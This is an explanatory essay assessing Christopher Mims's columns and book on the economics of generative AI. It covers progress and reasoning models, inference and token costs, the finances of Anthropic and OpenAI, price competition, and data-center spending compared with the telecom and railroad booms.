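# Christopher Mims on the Economics of Generative AI and the AI Investment Bubble

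## Mims and his May 2024 case that AI spending had run ahead

Christopher Mims is a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal. Since May 2024 he has been asking whether generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can earn back what companies are spending on it. The answer depends on four things, and Mims could be wrong about one and right about the rest: how fast the software is improving, what it costs to run, how much money is going into data centers, and how soon customers will pay enough to cover those costs.

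Mims joined the Journal in 2014 from the news site Quartz, where he was lead technology reporter, and has a degree in neuroscience and behavioral biology from Emory University, according to *Christopher Mims*, the Wall Street Journal's biography of him. On May 16, 2024, in a column titled *What I Got Wrong in a Decade of Predicting the Future of Tech*, he looked back on nearly 500 articles and drew five lessons from his mistakes. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who blogs about innovation, has summarized them. Mims concluded that upstarts topple big companies much less often than people in tech believe, and that human habit, more than invention, sets the pace of change. "I've made this error again and again," he wrote of forgetting the point about habit. He also concluded that founders tend to believe their own hype, that bubbles waste money but leave useful things behind, and that the public has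 more say over technology than he once thought. Two weeks later he applied the lesson about habit to AI.

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. An AI lab is a company whose main business is building AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Training is building a model, and inference is running it to answer requests. Sellers measure and price AI use in tokens, small units of text, often just part of a word.

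The financial terms mostly concern timing. Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Accountants don't charge it against profit all at once. They spread the cost over the asset's useful life, and the yearly charge is depreciation, so a $50,000 machine with a five-year life costs $10,000 a year on paper. The cash leaves much sooner, and it shows up in free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates from operations minus its capital spending. Annualized revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. A company that took in $100 million last month can quote $1.2 billion without ever having earned that much in twelve months. Commoditization is the process by which rival products become interchangeable, so that sellers compete on price. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer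 that then buys the supplier's products. And an investment bubble is spending, or asset prices, resting on expected earnings too high to come true. (The technology can be perfectly real. Plenty of bubbles have formed around things that worked.)

### The column of May 31, 2024

Mims began *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam* with the signs of a boom. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had just reported enormous revenue, and Elon Musk was promising human-level AI within a year. Mims thought that AI's abilities and investors' returns might still disappoint.

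Mims began by arguing that improvement in AI had slowed. Labs had made their models better mostly by training them on more text, and they were running out of it.

Mims next argued that if the leading AI companies slow down, the others catch up. Once everyone knows how to build something, the winner is whoever builds it most cheaply, as he had seen happen with electric vehicles. The best proprietary models were converging on similar test scores, and free ones from Meta and the French lab Mistral were not far behind. Anshu Sharma, chief executive of the data-privacy company Skyflow, thought Microsoft and Google could make their investments pay, but only by spending vast sums over a long time, which labs like OpenAI and Anthropic could not afford. Mims pointed to trouble already under way at smaller firms. A co-founder of Inflection AI had left for Microsoft that March with other employees,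 and the head of Stability AI had abruptly quit.

Mims also cited the cost of inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A model has to compute a new answer to every request, which takes far more computing than an ordinary web search. For a popular service, he wrote, inference ends up costing much more than training did. He admitted that actual numbers were "almost impossible to come by."

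Mims cited a figure that people were already using to argue that AI was a bubble. Sequoia, a venture-capital firm, had calculated that the industry spent $50 billion on Nvidia chips in 2023 and brought in $3 billion of revenue. That ratio, nearly 17 to 1, compares the full price of chips that last for years with a single year's revenue, and some of those chips had barely been used by the end of 2023. If they last five years, which is a disputed assumption, the yearly charge is $10 billion and the ratio falls to a little over 3 to 1.

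The comparison also understates the industry's spending, since it leaves out buildings, electricity and staff. The Sequoia figures give a rough idea of how far revenue had to grow, not of how much the industry lost. Mims seems to have partly recognized this, since he called the difference "alarming" but said in the same sentence that running costs mattered more to the industry's long-term health.

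Mims's last argument was about customers. In a survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, three in four white-collar workers said they used AI at work. Ramp, a company that manages corporate expenses, found that about a third of companies paid for at least one AI tool, up from 21% a year earlier. Mims took this as evidence of a "massive gulf" between people who play with AI and people who rely on it and pay for it. The inference is shaky because the survey counted workers while Ramp counted companies, and a single paying company may have thousands of users. Growth from 21% to about a third in a year also isn't obviously slow.

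His better argument was that the nature of the work would slow adoption. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told him that AI systems could help with parts of a job without replacing the person doing it, so they were unlikely to save companies much on payroll. Cappelli compared them to self-driving trucks, which have been slow to arrive partly because driving is only part of a truck driver's job. The models still made things up, so someone who knew the subject had to check their output. People also needed time and training to change how they worked.

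Mims used OpenAI as his example of expectations running ahead of sales. The company did not disclose its annual revenue, but the Financial Times had reported at least $2 billion, and investors valued the company at nearly $90 billion, about 45 times as much. A valuation reflects all expected future profits, so a high multiple is normal for a fast-growing company. But even if OpenAI doubled its revenue by 2025, as it hoped, a year's sales would be less than a twentieth of that valuation.

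Together, these claims form an argument about timing. Companies were paying for chips and data centers up front. If models stopped improving, fewer new uses would appear to fill that capacity. If the models were interchangeable, competition would push prices down while each answer stayed expensive to produce. If workers changed their habits slowly, revenue would come late even for good products. Mims thought spending was "probably getting ahead of itself," as it had in the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when telecom companies laid cable for traffic that came years after many of their investors had lost their money.

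### Whether progress was slowing

The argument about data depends on how labs trained the models of 2023, which learned to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Training on more text had reliably produced better models. But the labs had already used more or less the entire internet, and nobody had what Mims called "10 more internets' worth" of human writing.

The obvious substitute was synthetic data, meaning text generated by other AI models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who sold an AI startup to Uber in 2016, told Mims that synthetic data hadn't produced better self-driving cars and that plenty of evidence suggested it would do no better here. Marcus also said that gains had been only incremental over the previous fourteen and a half months, and that core capabilities had already "either reached a plateau" or at least slowed down. That period began in mid-March 2023,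 when OpenAI released GPT-4. Marcus was more or less claiming that nobody had yet built anything much better than GPT-4, which was defensible in the spring of 2024.

Mims also cited converging test scores, which are weaker evidence. Convergence is decent evidence of commoditization, but it is very little help in judging whether the whole field is advancing. AI models can score alike whether they are all improving quickly or slowly, and scores also converge when a test becomes too easy for every model.

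James Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied three days later. In *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?* (2024), he said it was too early to tell, and that anyone making an investment case would want to consider all of Mims's points carefully. He took no position on the plateau ("The technology itself will improve or it won't"). He argued mainly from evidence on adoption in a Goldman Sachs report, much of which supports Mims's case. Under 5% of American firms were using generative AI, and only 12% of the chief information officers in Goldman's survey planned to put 5% or more of their technology budgets into it in the coming year.

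Half of them, though, expected to spend that much within three years. Pethokoukis also cited Klarna, a Swedish payments company that credited AI with helping to cut its sales and marketing spending by 11% in one quarter. But Goldman expected most of the boost to the world economy to come after 2030, which offered little reassurance to anyone paying for data centers in 2024.

A change in how labs train models undid the plateau claim. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models, and o3 followed. After the usual training on text, the lab gives such a model problems whose answers software can check, such as calculations or programs that have to pass a set of tests. The model writes out many attempts step by step, the software marks them, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Researchers call this repeated process reinforcement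 learning.

Here the model trains on its own work, so a shortage of human writing matters much less. This is synthetic data in a sense, but an automatic check throws out the bad attempts. Marcus probably overlooked that check in his comparison with self-driving cars. Reasoning models also do better when they write more before answering, so a lab can improve accuracy by using more computing for each answer, though this makes each answer more expensive.

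The gains did not always look dramatic. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, excitement about the first reasoning models gave way to doubt during 2025, but AI itself had "neither gone to the moon nor has it hit a wall." Then programming changed quite suddenly. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. Programmers ran it inside Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write software, run it and fix the errors. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since."

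These are the impressions of enthusiastic programmers, but measurements point the same way. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task would take a skilled person. In *2026 AI and UX Predictions*, Nielsen (2026) forecast that models would handle tasks approaching a full work week by the end of the year. At midyear, he judged from METR's numbers that the direction was clearly right but the strongest version of the forecast was still unproven. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

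Mims and Marcus described the previous fourteen months fairly but forecast the next thirty badly. Mims had made an exception for "profound breakthroughs" but set it aside because these become "exceedingly rare," and one arrived less than four months later.

The failure of this claim undermines less of the column than one might expect. Mims complained that investors were counting both on AI getting much better very fast and on people adopting it quickly. They needed both, and so far only the improvement has clearly happened. Better models do weaken his point about narrow uses, since a system that can finish a day's programming has customers that the chatbots of 2024 did not, but they don't show whether anyone can sell the work at a profit.

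### The book and the later columns

In the 2024 column, Mims objected to the pace that investors seemed to assume for AI. Near the end, he wrote that none of this meant AI "won't, in the long run, transform all sorts of jobs and industries."

In January 2026 Mims published a book teaching people to use AI. Penguin Random House's page for *How to AI* describes twenty-four "laws" for curious or skeptical workers, among them "AI is an assistant, not a replacement." Mims prefers the phrase "simulated intelligence," which LLRX's *Book Review* (2026) explains to lawyers means, in practice, treating a model's output as a draft and checking it. According to SRI's *PARC Forum*, the announcement of a talk he gave on the book, his reporting found that the people who gain most know their field well enough to notice when the model is wrong.

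In his newsletter that month, Mims summed up the first law by writing that AI won't take your job but might make you "marginally more productive," which he called a surprisingly big deal for the whole economy. This is consistent with the 2024 column. A small gain spread over millions of workers can be worth a great deal to them and their employers even if the companies that built the data centers don't collect enough of it.

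One reader, commenting under the May 2024 column, guessed that it would be "the centerpiece of his next lookback," but Mims stood by his judgment for a good while. On April 25, 2025, in *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All*, he wrote that performance "might be plateauing," though reasoning models had by then been out for seven months. His main evidence was an experiment by the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a model on millions of turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The model gave usable routes 99% of the time, yet the street map implicit in its answers was nonsense, with routes that jumped over Central Park. When the researchers closed just 1% of the roads, its performance collapsed. The result is a striking example of how a model can succeed without understanding, but this model had learned from directions alone, and the experiment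 can't be used to judge how fast the big commercial systems were improving.

By January 9, 2026, Mims's emphasis had changed. In *Our AI Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed*, he described "a huge gap between what AI can already do today" and what most people were doing with it. Ram Bala, who teaches AI at Santa Clara University, told him that chatbots had been too error-prone for most people two years earlier but were now ready for general use. Mims also reported that users of Claude Code had found a way to get "finished, bug-free programs without human intervention," by having a small program repeatedly prompt the model to improve its own code. One of the laws in his book, published that month, is that AI "can't create finished products."

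In 2024 Mims had seen too few applications even for the most capable models. He now saw more applications than people had yet tried, and he expected that gap to take years to close. He still argued that adoption would be slow, but he no longer described a plateau. He did not mention the earlier column or say that he had changed his mind.

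## What AI costs to run and whether its sellers can profit

In May 2024 Mims had almost no figures to support his worry about the cost of running AI. By August 2025 he had some, which he published in the column *Cutting-Edge AI Was Supposed to Get Cheaper. It's More Expensive Than Ever*. It reported that developers who buy AI in bulk to build into their own software faced growing bills even though the price of a token kept dropping.

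The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. In a hypothetical example, a task uses 50,000 tokens at $10 per million and costs 50 cents. A year later, the price has fallen to $1 per million, but a newer model uses twenty times as many tokens, or one million, for the same task. The task now costs $1, twice as much as before.

Reasoning models are the ones that use so many tokens. Mims described them checking their own answers, searching the web and writing small programs to calculate things, even when the reply is one sentence long. Most of this is text the model writes, which costs more than text it reads. Anthropic charges five times as much for text its Opus models write as for text they read, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026).

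Mims collected rough token counts from several sources. The last column below shows what those tokens would cost at $3.44 per million, the average price for OpenAI's GPT-5 that Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI gave him.

| Task | Tokens | Cost at GPT-5's price |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chatbot answer | 50 to 500 | under 0.2 cents |
| Short document summary | 200 to 6,000 | up to 2 cents |
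| Basic help with code | 500 to 2,000 | up to 0.7 cents |
| Writing complex code | 20,000 to 100,000 or more | 7 to 34 cents or more |
| Analyzing a legal document | 75,000 to 250,000 or more | 26 to 86 cents or more |
| Multi-step work by an agent | 100,000 to 1 million or more | 34 cents to $3.44 or more |

A task done by an AI agent can cost thousands of times as much as an answer from a chatbot. But a million tokens from GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, cost about 10 cents. Theo Browne, whose service T3 Chat gives people access to dozens of models, told Mims that most users didn't need the most powerful ones, and he was looking for ways to nudge them toward "dumber" AI.

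Who pays for the extra tokens depends on how the seller charges. Notion, which sells productivity software, paid for them out of its profit. Its chief executive, Ivan Zhao, said that margins had been around 90% two years earlier and that about 10 percentage points of this now went to its AI suppliers. Replit, whose tool writes software, instead began charging more for harder requests, and many users said on Reddit that they were leaving. After its rival Cursor made a similar change, some customers used up a month's credits in a few days.

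Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Mims that the company had seen no significant loss of customers or slowdown in revenue. Martin Casado, an investor who sits on Cursor's board, said that startups giving up profit to win customers weren't necessarily at risk. Both have an interest in saying so. Mims worried that these startups were buying from companies that could undercut them. Google had just released its own free coding tool.

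### The same ability, or the newest model

The same AI work does not cost more than it did last year, but people often spend more because they use newer models for bigger jobs. This is why people can cite accurate numbers both for and against the claim that AI is "more expensive than ever."

Cottier told Mims that the cost of inference was falling tenfold a year. The chart printed with the column tracked the price per token at a given level of ability, so Mims had a good reply: cheaper tokens don't save money if the model uses far more of them. A year later Epoch AI published a measure that accounts for the number of tokens used. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the total cost of answering the questions was falling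 about 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first achieves it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling less than fivefold a year.

Token counts can fall too. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% right in April 2025, and a newer one needed about 5 million for the same score that December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell to about a third, the reverse of the pattern Mims describes.

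Epoch measured prices, which can fall because investors are covering the seller's losses. Nils Lehr, commenting under the Epoch article, expected the curve to be much flatter if it included those losses. Subsidy can explain part of the decline but hardly most of it. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% after launch. Even if that whole cut were a subsidy, and Epoch's figure already included it, the remaining fall would still be about 145-fold.

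Mims's headline is wrong about the AI people already had, but his explanation of the rising bills still holds, because customers often switched to newer models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports both points. It found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while much of the improvement in top scores came from models that cost more to run.

Total spending has risen as well. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that by June 2026 the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved during 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%, to five and a half times as many. At half the price, the bill comes to about 2.75 times what it was.

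These figures support Mims's point about bills, but they don't show that any particular task became more expensive. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, explained them with the Jevons paradox, named for an economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. When something gets cheaper, people find more uses for it. Bain's analysts found this happening with AI, but they also found companies upgrading to newer models and each request using more tokens, as Mims had described. Customers get more work done when they find new uses for AI, but may get only a slightly better answer from a newer model or a request that uses more tokens.

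Customers also can't double their AI spending indefinitely, which is a problem for anyone counting on that growth. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee.

### The accounts of an AI lab

Customers' growing bills help the labs only if the labs sell tokens for more than they cost to produce. A lab's gross profit is its revenue minus the cost of serving customers, which is mostly inference. Its gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. The lab has to use its gross profit to pay for training new models, staff, marketing and everything else. If those cost more than the gross profit, the lab has an operating loss.

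Anthropic's margin rose from -94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*. Epoch AI, using figures from the news site The Information, gives projected 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before depreciation. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation of leaked figures, puts training costs at $4.1 billion.

At a 40% margin, Anthropic's revenue of $4.5 billion costs $2.7 billion to serve and leaves $1.8 billion. Training costs turn that into a deficit of $2.3 billion. Other spending must then have been about $2.9 billion to produce the total loss, though this number is rough because the figures come from different documents and some are projections. Anthropic made money on its average request, but its total loss exceeded its revenue.

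Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so growth should fix this. With the same margin and the same $7 billion of training and other spending, Anthropic would have broken even on revenue of $17.5 billion. It took in nearly that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but its operating expenses that quarter were also $17.5 billion.

Anthropic published its results in a filing ahead of its stock-market listing, and Nolan (2026) covered them in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI gave its figures to investors, and they reached the press, as Dina (2026) recounts in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. "Adjusted" results leave out some expenses, most importantly the shares that companies give their employees as pay.

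| Lab and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | $2.2 billion profit | 19% |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | $2.5 billion profit | 15% |
| OpenAI, second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss | -150% |
| OpenAI, third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss | -109% |

Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic look somewhat bigger relative to OpenAI, but it can't explain the difference in profit.

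Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. About $2 billion of its expenses was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of another non-cash item, a rise in the value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

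Anthropic's gross margin is harder to determine, because its $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter covered more than serving customers. Sacra warns against calculating a margin from that figure, but the figure does allow a rough check. Subtracting all of this spending still leaves 42% of third-quarter revenue, and the same calculation for the second quarter leaves 52%. Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That estimate now looks low, unless Anthropic has large costs besides compute in serving customers.

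OpenAI is in much worse shape. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron made public, show $13.07 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is a loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, the loss fell to about $1.35 per dollar, or $1.09 excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, a figure that the Chinese financial site 金融界 gives in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

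Although the ratio improved, the loss grew. Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI added $3.3 billion of revenue and $4.1 billion of costs. Some of those costs were presumably for training models that will earn money later, but the reported totals don't separate training from inference, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI makes money on an average request.

Axios reported in early 2026 that a lab effectively loses money every time someone sends a complex query. As a general claim, that is hard to reconcile with the 40% margin in the same article, but it could easily be true of heavy users on a flat monthly subscription, who pay the same however long the model works. In the August 2025 column, Mims cited OpenAI's finance chief as saying that three-quarters of the company's revenue came from people paying $20 a month. In November 2026, OpenAI's president said businesses now supplied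 more than half, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Businesses that pay by the token bear the cost of long answers, so this shift should help OpenAI's margins.

Old AI models lose their value quickly, which makes it hard for a lab to become profitable by training less and selling the models it already has. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) small enough for a home computer trail the leading models by a year or less. If a lab has to keep training to have something worth charging for, training looks more like a permanent cost of staying in business than a temporary investment.

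### Whether AI becomes a commodity

The best support for Mims's 2024 prediction that AI would become a commodity is data from Ramp, the expense-management company. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The share of use going to the most advanced models dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month. The heaviest-spending 1% of companies cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

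The average price fell partly because labs cut prices and partly because customers chose cheaper models. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, said that companies were steering employees toward mid-tier models because these "are also really good." When a lab released a better model, the average price of its tokens jumped and then declined. Earlier in the year, the head of the AI company Writer told Axios that the labs would raise prices once they went public "because they have to." So far prices have fallen, though the labs may still raise them.

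Still, businesses in September paid Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents, a gap too wide for a true commodity. Some of that gap probably reflects Anthropic's customers choosing larger models, but that also means they were willing to pay for better ones. Kharazian thought Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that the advantage was shrinking.

Price competition has hurt Anthropic's finances less than one might expect. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3.5% of third-quarter sales. Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity that it rented on short terms, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. It rented this capacity because it was short of computers, which would be surprising if customers saw no difference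 between its product and its rivals'.

Cheap open-weight models have had less effect than one would expect from Mims's argument. Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open or Chinese models, though Ramp could easily miss a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) offers a reason for the low number in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. He argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because the leading labs' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of ability. OpenAI has priced Luna below some Chinese open-weight models.

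This explains how the labs keep their customers, but a lab that matches its cheapest competitor can charge no more than that competitor does. PitchBook's analysts think the lowest prices are below the cost of serving the customer and that lenders are covering the difference. If they are right, some of the competition will end when the lending does, and the lowest prices could rise.

Mims's book goes further than commoditization with the rule that "AI is a feature, not a product." He came close to explaining the business logic in IT Brew's interview *What's the best way to adapt to AI?*, when asked whether companies would replace the software they rent with programs that AI writes for them. He thought they mostly wouldn't, because someone still has to own the data, keep it secure and supply the software to a whole company. On this view, AI improves products that people already buy, and the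 companies selling those products keep their customers.

Notion fits the first half of this rule. Its users buy a place to write and organize their work, and AI makes it better. But Notion's margin fell, and the money went to the labs. A parts supplier can do very well if few others can make the part, as Nvidia has with chips. People who pay for ChatGPT are also buying AI as a product. The rule may be good advice for a company deciding what to build, but it has not been good at predicting which companies get paid.

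OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she wanted to stop counting tokens and have business customers pay only for completed work. If a model then used a million tokens on a job it could have done with fifty thousand, OpenAI would pay for the extra tokens instead of the customer.

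## Data-center spending and the comparison with railroads and telecoms

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computers that run their models, while some larger tech companies can afford to own theirs. In *Silicon Valley’s New Strategy: Move Slow and Build Things* (August 1, 2025), Mims calculated that seven large tech companies had a record $102.5 billion in combined capital spending in their latest quarters. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent nearly $96 billion of that, and Apple, Nvidia and Tesla spent the other $6.7 billion.

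Mims compared these companies to the railroads and steelmakers of the late nineteenth century. He argued that the rewards go to whoever invents fastest while a technology is young, then to whoever owns the physical assets people need to use it once it matures. His example of a company at a disadvantage was OpenAI, which repeatedly needed more cash from investors, had struggled to get its giant Stargate data center going, and was losing engineers to Meta. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told him there were hardly any signs that anyone would disrupt the giants soon.

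Mims didn't warn of a bubble in this column, use the word, or ask whether the data centers would earn back their cost. The column is still compatible with the one he wrote fourteen months earlier, which compared AI spending to the fiber-optic boom. A company can spend $100 billion on data centers, get $60 billion back, and still end up ahead of a rival that couldn't afford to build any, so long as its older businesses can absorb the loss.

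The claim about rivals has held up only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a lab can evidently compete without owning its data centers. But renting them is expensive, as Anthropic's short-term rentals were.

### AI spending and economic growth

The column cites Neil Dutta, head of economic research at Renaissance Macro Research, who said that capital spending on AI had contributed more to US growth over the previous two quarters than all of consumer spending. A commenter called this "at least misleading" because consumers account for about 68% of the economy. Another replied that Dutta's claim was about growth.

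The second reader had the arithmetic right. A category's contribution to growth is its share of the economy times its own growth rate. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services a year, including $68 for consumers and $4 of computers and software for businesses. If consumer spending rises by 0.5%, it adds 34 cents. If spending on computers and software rises by 20%, it adds 80 cents, more than twice as much, even though consumers still spend 14 times as much in total. If businesses spend the same $4.80 the next year, that spending adds nothing to growth. AI spending therefore has to keep rising to keep boosting growth.

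Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians count a foreign server as investment and then subtract it as an import. If 60 cents of the extra 80 cents went to servers from abroad, the net contribution to GDP is 20 cents, less than consumer spending contributes.

Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Spending on AI data centers is so massive* that Renaissance Macro defined AI spending as information-processing equipment plus software. That definition includes many ordinary office computers. According to Fortune (2025), the Harvard economist Jason Furman found that the same category was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman added that the economy probably would have grown without the boom.

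Three economists at the Bank of Italy then subtracted the imports. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give these contributions to growth, in percentage points at an annual rate:

| Quarter of 2025 | Tech investment, minus tech imports | Consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Before the subtraction, tech investment had added more than a full point in the first quarter, far more than consumers did. So Dutta had a case if the question is what Americans were buying, but not if it is what they were producing. (The table is a little hard on AI, since consumers buy imports too and their column doesn't subtract them.)

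The net effect also varies from quarter to quarter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, makes a similar calculation (reported in Axios, 2026). In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to US growth, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving a net contribution of about 0.14. In the next quarter the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of all US growth. Official statistics may also miss some of the benefit. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added about 0.3 points a year since 2022, of which measured GDP captured only about 0.1 (Fortune, September 2025).

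These figures don't show whether the investment is a good one, because a data center adds to GDP while workers are building it, whether or not anyone ever pays to use it. Within weeks of the column, Dutta himself warned that data centers might be crowding out other activity, such as homebuilding, and said of the boom that "it's not doing much to the real economy, at least not yet" (Ma, 2025, *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*).

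### How large the boom is by historical standards

H.W. Brands, a historian at the University of Texas at Austin, cautioned Mims against taking the comparison with the old industrial giants too far. He was struck by how few people today's companies employ relative to their wealth. But he saw a strong parallel in antitrust enforcement, which tends to come long after companies have peaked.

Mims took his comparison of scale from Paul Kedrosky, an investor who writes about technology. Kedrosky said that AI infrastructure spending, as a share of GDP, had already passed spending on telecom and internet infrastructure in the dot-com boom. In a July 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), he suggested that AI capital spending might reach about 2% of US GDP that year, using a standard multiplier to include knock-on effects. He estimated that this spending was around 20% of the railroads' peak. The investor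 Tomasz Tunguz gives that peak as 6% of GDP, in 1870. A fifth of 6% is 1.2%, which is probably close to Kedrosky's estimate without the multiplier.

The telecom half of the claim was premature. In *Will data centers crash the economy?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) pointed out that Kedrosky's chart showed telecom spending in 2020, when companies were building 5G networks. Telecom spending had reached $120 billion in 2000, or around 1.2% of GDP, and AI spending had roughly matched that level in August 2025. Smith thought the larger point held anyway because AI spending was still rising.

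Spending has risen sharply since then. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The total could reach $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. At that pace, the four companies would spend in about seven weeks what Mims found them spending in a quarter. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's lab xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more.

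In a $30 trillion economy, $740 billion is about 2.5% of GDP. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, and much of the rest is for warehouses and delivery. Some of the money also goes to data centers abroad, but the total leaves out data centers that the companies lease. Even after subtracting a third, AI spending would be about 1.6% of GDP, clearly above the telecom peak and far below railroad spending.

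### What the telecom builders left behind

In the late 1990s, telecom companies spent more than $100 billion laying fiber-optic cable across the United States, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). They believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at Bell Labs at the time, found that traffic doubled every year for most of the decade. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days would grow about 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold at the rate Odlyzko found.

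Internet use was growing very fast while telecom companies were going broke. Level 3, a new fiber company, spent about $110 million a week on its network, and its stock then lost 95% of its value. WorldCom and Global Crossing collapsed. Much of the cable sat unused for more than a decade, until video streaming and other new uses began to fill it in the early 2010s. Viewers and streaming services benefited from a network that others had lost money building.

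Something similar happened in Britain in the 1840s, when railway spending exceeded 7% of GDP. Between 1840 and 1852 the network nearly quintupled, to 7,300 miles, but it brought in only a quarter of the revenue its builders had expected.

Mims has drawn some comfort from this pattern, concluding in May 2024 that bubbles leave useful things behind. How much they leave depends on how long the assets last, and AI compares badly on that measure. Kedrosky wrote in the July 2025 post that "we aren't building century-long infrastructure." IEEE ComSoc reports that analysts mostly expect AI chips to last three to five years. In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman (2025), Kedrosky estimated that chips and other equipment account for 60% to 70% of a data center's cost.

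Suppose one company spends $100 billion on fiber that lasts twenty years. Another spends $100 billion on data centers, with $65 billion going to chips that last four years and the rest to buildings and power equipment that last twenty. Yearly depreciation is $5 billion for the first company and $18 billion for the second. If customers arrive ten years late, the fiber still has ten years of use left, while the data-center company has its buildings, cooling and power connection but must buy new chips before it can serve anyone.

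Kedrosky probably overstated how quickly chips wear out. He told Krugman that training runs them so hot that they last about two and a half years on average before failing, and that a data center with 10,000 or 20,000 of them would have a failure every three or four hours. These numbers don't agree. With 20,000 chips, a failure every three or four hours implies an average life of about seven to nine years, and even with 10,000 it implies at least three and a half. Chips also become obsolete, but Carpinelli and colleagues point out that owners can move older chips to less demanding work, and that a short life matters less if the chips earn back their price quickly.

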